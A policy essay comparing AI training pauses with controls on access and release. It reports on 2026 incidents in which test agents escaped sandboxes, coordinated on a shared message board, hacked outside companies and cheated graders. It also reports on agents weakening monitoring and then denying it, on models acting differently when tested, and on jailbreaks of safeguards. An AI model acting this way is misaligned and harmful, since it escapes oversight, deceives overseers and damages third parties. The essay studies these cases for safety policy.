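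Both men had something to gain. Meta gave away its Llama models and would have had to comply with any rule on developers, while Ng ran an AI investment fund and several companies. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed SB 1047 (Fortune, 2024). These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they matter because regulating applications moves the legal duties from a few large developers to thousands of businesses that know much less about the models.

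LeCun's view also depended on his estimate of what language models could do. He told the Senate that they had limited ability to reason and that even the most powerful AI was quite far from human intelligence. By November 2026, according to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics. LeCun still thinks the industry's focus on language models leads to a dead end, but the case for leaving research alone is weaker now that models can do more.

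The motor comparison works well for a chat window but badly for an agent on the open internet, which, unlike a motor, can search for ways to finish a job. Regulators also sometimes set rules for components. According to an article in Lawfare, US aviation rules cover several stages. The Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover pilots, maintenance and where planes may land. The agency also certifies engines separately. So the distinction between technology and applications doesn't show that governments should regulate only one of them.

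### Models as insiders

In an essay published on 10 October 2026, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat every frontier model as an insider risk. An insider risk is someone who already has access to an organisation's systems and could misuse it or let an attacker in by mistake. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reasoning that engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to particular code but can't trace a model's behaviour to its weights or training data. He concludes that companies should assume that a model could be compromised and "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

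NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026) lists his seven principles, which would change how the wholesaler works. A different model or an independent mechanism would check large payments, since no model should verify its own work. The payment system would enforce the rule on new accounts, so the agent could not grant itself an exception. The company would keep records that the agent could not alter, test the whole system continually, and have someone other than the model audit it. An employee could stop the agent mid-task. If something still went wrong, the company would promptly tell the people affected.

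Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, compares limiting an AI model's access with how banks limit their employees' access. A bank doesn't give an analyst signing rights on the treasury account just for being brilliant, because ability and authority are separate questions. Neely adds that these limits don't require companies to adopt AI more slowly.

Microsoft also sells such controls. Microsoft (2025) announced on its product roadmap that its Insider Risk Management product detects risky use of AI. Nadella's advice is still sound for a company that buys a model from someone else. It's harder to apply at a frontier laboratory, where the same company supplies the intelligence and has authority over it. The comparison with employees is also limited, because a dishonest employee risks prison and works at human speed, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model that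 all have the same weakness.

Some practitioners had drawn similar conclusions a month earlier, after Amodei called for a slower pace. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California said that once a system can start work by itself, the real safety work is setting permissions and requiring human approval. He added that slowing a few leading companies would not stop global progress. Maya Mikhailov, who has a commercial interest of her own as head of the AI company Savvi AI, said that most business customers don't use the newest models. She also thinks the laboratories have a financial reason to slow down, since selling existing models costs less than training new ones, and new rules might hurt their cheaper rivals.

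### Present harm and slow adoption

Probably the strongest practical reason to put access first is that people can already misuse existing models, and a training pause would not change that. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects AI-generated fakes, told PYMNTS that AI agents already file an insurance-style claim, forge the paperwork and pass voice verification on the follow-up call, with no person involved. According to the security site Educated Guesswork, existing models are also good enough for sophisticated cyberattacks.

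Colman also said that new capabilities turn up in attacks on bank contact centres about three to six months after release, and that attacks spread in weeks while defences are added only as fast as banks can procure them. This is a reason to slow down as well as to improve controls. If new capabilities arrived less often, banks would have more time to buy defences against the previous ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor think society has more time than this suggests, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. In one US survey they cite, 40% of adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Many hospitals, courts and insurers still predict people's behaviour with decades-old statistical methods. These organisations are slow partly because they worry about safety. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests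 but missed two thirds of cases in use.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that they often use it without asking their employers. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. AI laboratories adopt their own models faster than anyone else, and their use matters most if the worry is AI that builds better AI.

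Narayanan and Kapoor now accept part of this. They wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary jobs to change gradually, but it gives much less protection against criminals and almost none against mistakes inside the laboratories.

### Access that nobody granted

The second premise assumes that a model works within the permissions people set, but a sufficiently capable model can change those permissions by finding a flaw in the software that enforces them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* names three such incidents in 2026, in which OpenAI's models reached systems at RubyGems, an Australian government health portal and Hugging Face.

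Supporters of access controls can reply that these were containment failures, so the remedy is better containment. Engineers can remove unnecessary connections and use mathematical proof to check the most important software. Capable models can also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated tools have found vulnerabilities at superhuman scale for years, and that defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems.

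This is a good reply as long as the defences improve as fast as the models. Suppose that an agent has to get past three independent barriers to reach a forbidden system, and that an attempt has a 1% chance of passing each one. It passes all three once in a million attempts. If a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 100 attempts a day, one will reach the system about every ten days.

If the next model passes each barrier 5% of the time, the chance of escape per attempt becomes 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the same agents get out 12 or 13 times a day. Being five times as likely to pass each barrier leads to 125 times as many escapes. Two more barriers of the same quality would reduce escapes to about one a month. These figures assume that the barriers fail independently, but in practice one stolen password may open several.

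So engineers can restore the protection if they know how capable the new model is before they connect it to anything. Even Zvi, a strong supporter of slowing down, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards for today's systems solve most problems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. It is unclear whether companies will find out in time that the old safeguards no longer suffice.

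### When a model behaves well under test

Tests may not show whether a model is safe, because it may behave differently when it recognises one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that around half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

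Nadella's approach offers a partial answer, because it doesn't require the model to be good. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An ‘Insider Risk’* quotes him as writing that the most trustworthy system is the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". If the wholesaler's agent can't pay a new account by itself, its behaviour in last month's tests doesn't matter much. On this point, access controls are better than pausing until tests prove a model safe.

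Barriers still depend on tests, because a company has to know what a model can do to choose the right ones. A model that hides its abilities could make weak barriers look adequate. Companies also tend to give an agent more access once it has a good record. But an embezzler can spend years earning the trust that makes a large theft possible, and a few months of correct payments would not rule out the same pattern in an agent.

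### Harm that nobody can undo

People usually improve access controls by learning from failures. A company discovers that its AI agent has paid a fraudster, changes the rule that allowed it, and loses less the next year. Learning this way doesn't help if the first failure is a pandemic, or if an AI system copies itself beyond anyone's reach.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that if an agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed data on a catastrophic scale, its maker's later bankruptcy would be little comfort. They propose avoiding such concentration of control and building defences that work whatever the cause of a disaster. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, would help against a terrorist with or without a chatbot. They also consider bans fragile, because a single discovery that made training cheaper could undo one and leave a society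 that had relied on it with few other defences.

That is a good reason not to rely only on a ban. But building resilience takes years of legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the US government as poor at this kind of work. They support pre-release evaluations partly because these could give defenders more time to prepare, so they disagree with supporters of a slowdown mostly about how much time defenders need and what is worth giving up to get it.

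### Who decides what a model can reach

All of these objections concern the unstated premise that people can keep deciding what access a model has. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident in this premise because they don't expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. For example, they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about that, the employee who has to approve a payment becomes a much weaker barrier.

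AI Futures Project rejects this premise. It expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that current assumptions about what it can't do no longer apply. A limit on access would then last only until a model got around it or persuaded someone to remove it.

The two camps are closer than they may seem. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan argued that people will remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task that someone can specify, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He considers this bottleneck essential for staying in control. He calls full recursive self-improvement, which could remove the bottleneck, a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds.

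Like Anthropic's 14-day wait, a rule of this kind would be a deployment control that slows the development of later models. People who think laboratories are close to automating their own research have reason to want such a rule now, and perhaps a limit on training in case the rule fails. Narayanan doesn't think laboratories are close. He notes that Anthropic's own chart still puts the highest level of automation at 0%.

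## How well do controls on release and use work?

In 2026, companies repeatedly tested whether people can keep deciding what a model has access to, which is partly a practical question. Between April and November, Anthropic and OpenAI held some models back, gave others only to vetted users, and put filters on the ones they sold to everyone. Anthropic also switched off two models three days after releasing them.

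Ansari lists twenty mechanisms that a government could require while a model is in use. Six monitor the model, seven verify what the monitoring shows, and seven restrict what the model does. For fifteen of them, at least one large provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. Examples include request logs, output filters, rate limits and ways to suspend a customer. Most of the other five would let an outsider check the provider's claims, for instance through cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer.

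A tool can be available and still not stop anyone. Ansari also rates each mechanism against different opponents.

| Who is trying to get round the controls | Mechanisms rated adequate, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| A user with few resources | 13 |
| A user with moderate resources | 6 |
| A user with a state's resources | 3 |
| A state running the model on its own computers | 0 |

These are mostly one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed exactly on five. But the pattern is plausible, because companies built these controls to stop customers from misusing models that the companies themselves run.

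### Testing, and deciding not to release

Before release, a developer needs to know what a model can do and whether the model will do it unasked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers both for GPT-6 Astra. In early August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities and said it would slow the model's development. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had them. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without a person guiding each step.

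Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Tests like these can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is harder to show that the model won't use it. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra's result is more reassuring if there were many runs. A model that cheats 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 runs without cheating. 80,000 Hours reported that Astra can also often tell when someone is testing it.

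OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Later that month, the day before its developers' conference, it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not met its safety requirements. Israel National News quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Cancelling a release so close to the conference suggests that OpenAI will accept some commercial cost for safety. But OpenAI made both decisions by its own standards, and it had released GPT-6 Astra even though outside testers could not say whether it was safe.

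Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the aim is to make sure safety and security measures keep up with development. Existing models stay on sale, so the pause does not reduce misuse of those models. It also protects the public only until a rival releases something similar. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

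A developer can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 but that staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Withholding the model kept it away from criminals but did not reduce any danger from its use inside the company.

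### Vetted users first

A company can also release a model only to people it has checked. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Its Project Glasswing gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

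Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners soon found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

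Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Openwall (2026) quotes the full ledger, which listed 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities that day, 97 of them patched. Anthropic pointed out that most of the usual 90-day period for repairs remained.

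Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger and a larger number that Anthropic had withdrawn or listed twice. VulnCheck says on its blog that it therefore doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of findings are real. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the data fishy in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details.

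Organisations that fix their own code did better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already generally available. So early access helped well-staffed companies a great deal, while many volunteer projects mainly ended up with more flaws to fix.

### Filters and false alarms

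In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. By 9 June, it thought its own safeguards were strong enough, and it released the next model in two versions, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The two versions have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable depends largely on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. If a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

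Before the launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders tried to break the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards were not there. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time.

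Safeguards this cautious also stop many harmless requests. Anthropic's first filter for biology and chemistry sent most questions in those fields to the weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the alternative was to delay Fable's release until the company had a more precise filter.

False alarms are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose that attackers account for 100 of every million sessions, and that a classifier flags 99% of attackers' sessions and 4% of the rest. It catches 99 attackers and interrupts about 40,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged session in 400 involves an attacker. Many of the innocent people will be security workers, because searching for a flaw to fix looks much like searching for one to exploit.

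People can at least complain about a restriction they can see. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune the next day that the company had walked this back.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

Developers also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts, about a fifth of Sol's 41%.

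An attacker can try again, however. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts on Astra would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59%. What happens after a refusal matters as much as the refusal rate. Let p be the chance that the model complies with one attempt, and c the chance that a refused attempt gets the account closed. The chance of success before the account closes is

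p / (p + (1 − p)c).

The table uses OpenAI's two refusal rates and invented values for everything else.

| What the attacker can do | Success if the model refuses 59% | Success if it refuses 91.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Try once | 41% | 8.5% |
| Try ten times | 99% | 59% |
| Keep trying, with a 20% chance that each refusal closes the account | 78% | 32% |
| Keep trying, with a 50% chance that each refusal closes the account | 58% | 16% |
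| Open ten accounts, with a 20% chance of closure after each refusal | Over 99% | 98% |

Better refusals and better monitoring each help, and using both helps more. But an attacker who can open ten accounts gets past both unless the company checks who its customers are.

Real attempts are not independent. A trick that works once will often work again, and its inventor can post it online, but some requests may fail however often someone repeats them. OpenAI also has safeguards besides refusals, including classifiers and later review of suspicious accounts, so 8.5% is not the share of attacks that succeed against the whole system.

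The rate also counts every failure equally, whether the model reveals something found in any textbook or helps someone shut down a hospital. It doesn't show how many legitimate requests the model refused, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Finally, it covers only harm that a user asks for, so it misses cases such as an agent breaking into a system to finish an innocent task.

### Identity checks, permissions and monitoring

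OpenAI planned to give Astra's strongest hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to defenders in a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still limits that model, the most capable in its class, to security teams and life scientists who have passed its checks. Anthropic designed its programme for biologists to remove only the biology and chemistry filters, since biologists don't need help with hacking.

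Vetting works well for a few hundred known organisations but not for millions of customers. Large providers can link requests to an account, but Ansari notes that this falls short of the full identity checks regulators require banks to carry out. A careful criminal may also use a respectable company's account.

Limits on what an agent may do are readily available but take work to set up. All four providers in Ansari's survey (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) let customers specify which tools an agent can call and with what inputs. In May 2026 only OpenAI offered a complete, ready-made sealed environment for agents to work in, while the other three mostly gave customers guidance on building their own. The protection therefore depends on how well thousands of businesses build these environments.

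Monitoring deals with what other controls miss. For Astra, classifiers read the model's written reasoning and actions, and automatically stop a task that seems to go beyond what the user authorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If another company's software called the model, the task ends. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially by long-running agents.

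This kind of monitoring depends on a model's written reasoning, but Ansari points out that this reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Astra also wrote down less when it knew that someone was reading. Attackers can also split a task into harmless-looking pieces. To detect this, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, including traffic from business customers who would otherwise store nothing. It is preparing a version that checks the data on the customer's own systems.

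### Withdrawing a model

If other controls fail, a company that hosts its model can switch it off. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

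The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming work more often.

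Anthropic was defending its own product, but it reports that US government testers also judged the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If its account is right, the withdrawal took a useful tool away from defenders for almost three weeks, while attackers could use other models for the same purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries.

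The case shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, but the government had no agreed way to judge whether a failure was serious enough to justify withdrawal. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun to draft a scale that would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's method would score low on what it adds to existing tools, since older models could do the same.

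### The law at release

The government used export controls because, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges, current law doesn't give it enough power to block dangerous releases. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this an escalation in the use of export controls.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on promoting AI innovation and security. According to Blockchain News, it allows federal agencies to examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Companies take part voluntarily. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House met the largest companies in August about a framework for these reviews but kept the document private, which annoyed smaller laboratories. Even companies that had seen it did not know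 how long a review would take or who would examine the model.

The US government has some experience testing AI models. In May it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Several leading companies have since promised President Trump that they will police their own models.

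In June, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. Anthropic's version of the proposal sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and would apply to developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue.

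| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | In effect, but voluntary for companies | A review of up to 30 days |
| US export controls | Lifted from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June | Can bar foreign nationals from a model |
| Amodei's June proposal | Not law | Would let the government block or reverse a release |
| EU AI Act | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2026 | Testing and risk reduction; the Commission can order a withdrawal |
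| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published report at release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Published safety information, but no approval |

The EU's rules are the only ones now in force that include a general power to remove a model from the market for safety reasons. Amodei has expanded his proposal since June. According to Mathur, in November he wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases, so his plan is no longer only a deployment control.

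### Models that nobody can recall

Nearly all these controls work only if the developer, or a company it trusts, runs the model. Whoever runs an open-weight model can leave out filters, identity checks and logs, and the developer can't recall the model.

Ansari groups safeguards by where they are. Some are in the weights, such as trained refusals, and further training can remove them for very little money. Others are in the software that runs the model, such as limits on tools, and the hosting company applies the rest, such as account suspensions. The last two kinds can survive changes to the weights, but someone who runs an open-weight model at home controls the software and has no hosting company. The remaining options are to prevent the weights from being published or to control the chips, which would need agreement between states.

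Publication still matters less if open-weight models are far behind. The best ones are mostly Chinese, and Amodei estimates that Chinese models in general are six to twelve months behind American ones. If that holds for hacking, anyone might be able to run something like Mythos Preview without safeguards sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. Staged release would then have given defenders six to twelve months to prepare, part of which has already passed. Some useful hacking ability was available earlier. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, was one of the eight models that reproduced the demonstration in Amazon's report.

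So restricting the best hosted models mostly delays the spread of their abilities. The delay is useful while defenders repair software, but it isn't reliable protection against a danger that takes years to prepare for. It is less useful still if developers elsewhere can use the hosted models to catch up. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude's abilities into competing models, so one of Fable's classifiers screens for such requests and passes them to Opus 4.8. If the classifier misses some, suspending the account later won't recover the answers, and anyone who trains a new model on them can publish it without Fable's safeguards.

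## Can a model do harm before release, and did the 2026 training pauses help?

A filter, an identity check or a government review at release can't prevent harm in the months before, when only the developer has the model. The model is already running during those months. It uses real software in RL training, staff and outside evaluators test it, and employees may use it to write the company's code.

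METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model just before release comes too late, because someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist, an employee can misuse the model, and a model with broad permissions inside the company can do damage there without being asked to. A month later, METR (2025) said it did not think its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could rule out all large-scale risks, partly because tests before release don't address internal use. When it evaluated GPT-5, METR considered three dangers that can arise even if a model has no customers: AI that greatly speeds up AI research, AI that keeps itself running and evades shutdown, and AI that misleads researchers or sabotages their work.

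It was reasonable at the time to reply that a developer's staff are few and known and the company can watch everything they do, whereas release exposes a model to millions of strangers. But this is reassuring only if the company is watching, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had not been watching closely enough.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw, then bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI left its usual safeguards off to measure the most the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. The sandboxes had no internet access, but they shared one internal service for installing software packages.

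OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to reinforcement learning training in May. An agent needed a file that was missing from its task, so it left a note on a shared service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began to leave their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and they later shared the method. In late June they made themselves administrators of the service, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it crashed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

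Agents that were stuck on their tasks then looked for the answers elsewhere. By OpenAI's count, they found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and used these with previously unknown flaws to run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copy four private code repositories. They also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and stored material in a stranger's account at another company. From 13 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster.

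Some agents refused to join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then carried on after a fellow agent posted "GO". Most agents had already obtained the hidden string by cheating. Many kept going because the test's public code suggested that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

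OpenAI considers the message boards central to the incident, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose that escaping takes three separate discoveries, and that an agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone escapes once in a million runs, so if 1,000 agents try separately, there is about a 0.1% chance that any of them escapes. If they share their discoveries, only one agent needs to make each. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 99.99%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a test of one agent can greatly understate what a thousand can do together.

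### How OpenAI found out

An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff who investigated traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board and a way onto the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

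Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July, after an alarm about the attack on its research cluster led staff to credentials that Hugging Face recognised. This was eight weeks after agents first got onto the internet through the shared service.

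OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It believes its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, although OpenAI made the claim after studying exactly what these agents did. Monitoring was only part of the problem, because the alarm on 27 June had worked and people had let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false.

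An outside review found more gaps. In METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its internal agents. With deep access to the company, they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring RL training runs when they began testing, which is hard to reconcile with its August statement that it had been monitoring many of its frontier runs before the incident. By the end of August, OpenAI required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the rule covers all inference with tools.

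METR had tried something similar at Anthropic. Wiblin says in *Landmark new METR report* that a tester spent three weeks inside the company, imagining they were an evil Claude and working out how to get away with starting a rogue deployment there.

### Other incidents

Like OpenAI's tests, tests of Anthropic, Meta and Google models reached outside systems. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic announced on 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, that Claude had hacked three organisations. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse AI had hacked another company after a mistake in the set-up of a test by the security firm Irregular gave the model internet access. In September, Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies during a security test in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Google disclosed this only after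 The Wall Street Journal asked.

OpenAI has published a longer list, with 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. In one, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September, and the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October, OpenAI described two newer cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported.

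These are only the incidents that companies found and chose to disclose, or that someone else found first. The real number could be much higher. OpenAI's list may be long partly because it looked harder than other companies did.

### Would better access controls have been enough?

On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It has some evidence for this. In a test it built afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. OpenAI also has a second model that can review risky actions before an agent takes them. In early experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

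This makes a good case for controls on access, since OpenAI could have applied all of them without changing the weights. But OpenAI's commercial filters would have provided part of the protection by making the test impossible, because they are meant to stop dangerous hacking and ExploitGym required hacking. A company that wants to measure a model's most dangerous abilities has to turn such filters off and rely on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and thought it was sound.

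A 100-fold reduction may also be too small when a company runs thousands of agents. No model had solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Suppose OpenAI ran each of the 198 tasks ten times, and agents attacked the infrastructure in 56% of runs, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in a later test. That would produce about 1,100 attacks. A 100-fold reduction would leave about 11, and any agent that succeeded could tell the others how. This is only an illustration, since the two figures come from different experiments, but it shows why OpenAI also needed better isolation.

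The incident is much stronger evidence against the view that regulation can wait until release. The model mainly responsible was a prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release, so even a very strict approval process for new products would not have applied to it.

A compute threshold would probably have missed the prototype too. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, so a cap at the size of existing models would have let the company train it. The prototype differed in its RL training. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had accidentally rewarded some cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI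 later found that this kind of probing had increased during one training run that contributed to the prototype.

Supporters of limits on training can fairly point out that the dangerous behaviour developed during training. If OpenAI had halted this RL training in May, the prototype would not have broken into Hugging Face in July. A sandbox that really had no internet connection would also have prevented the break-in, with less disruption to research. The incident therefore mostly supports controlling access, starting with the first training run in which a model uses tools.

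### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work after the incident, for different lengths of time.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters running code or using tools with possible internet access | Immediately after the incident | Resumed case by case under tighter controls |
| The prototype and models derived from it | 25 July | OpenAI moved the prototype's weights to restricted storage |
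| RL training of its latest models intended for release | After the incident | Resumed on a smaller scale after two weeks |
| Internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | 7 August | Resumed as each piece of work met the rules |
| Its largest planned RL run | Before 18 August | Started again on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | By 1 September | Still on hold on 1 September |

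The two-week halt is the part that most resembles a training pause. OpenAI announced it on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which did not mention halting pretraining. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses and extend monitoring to more of the company's work. The largest run stayed on hold while OpenAI trained models on a smaller scale and tested how they behaved.

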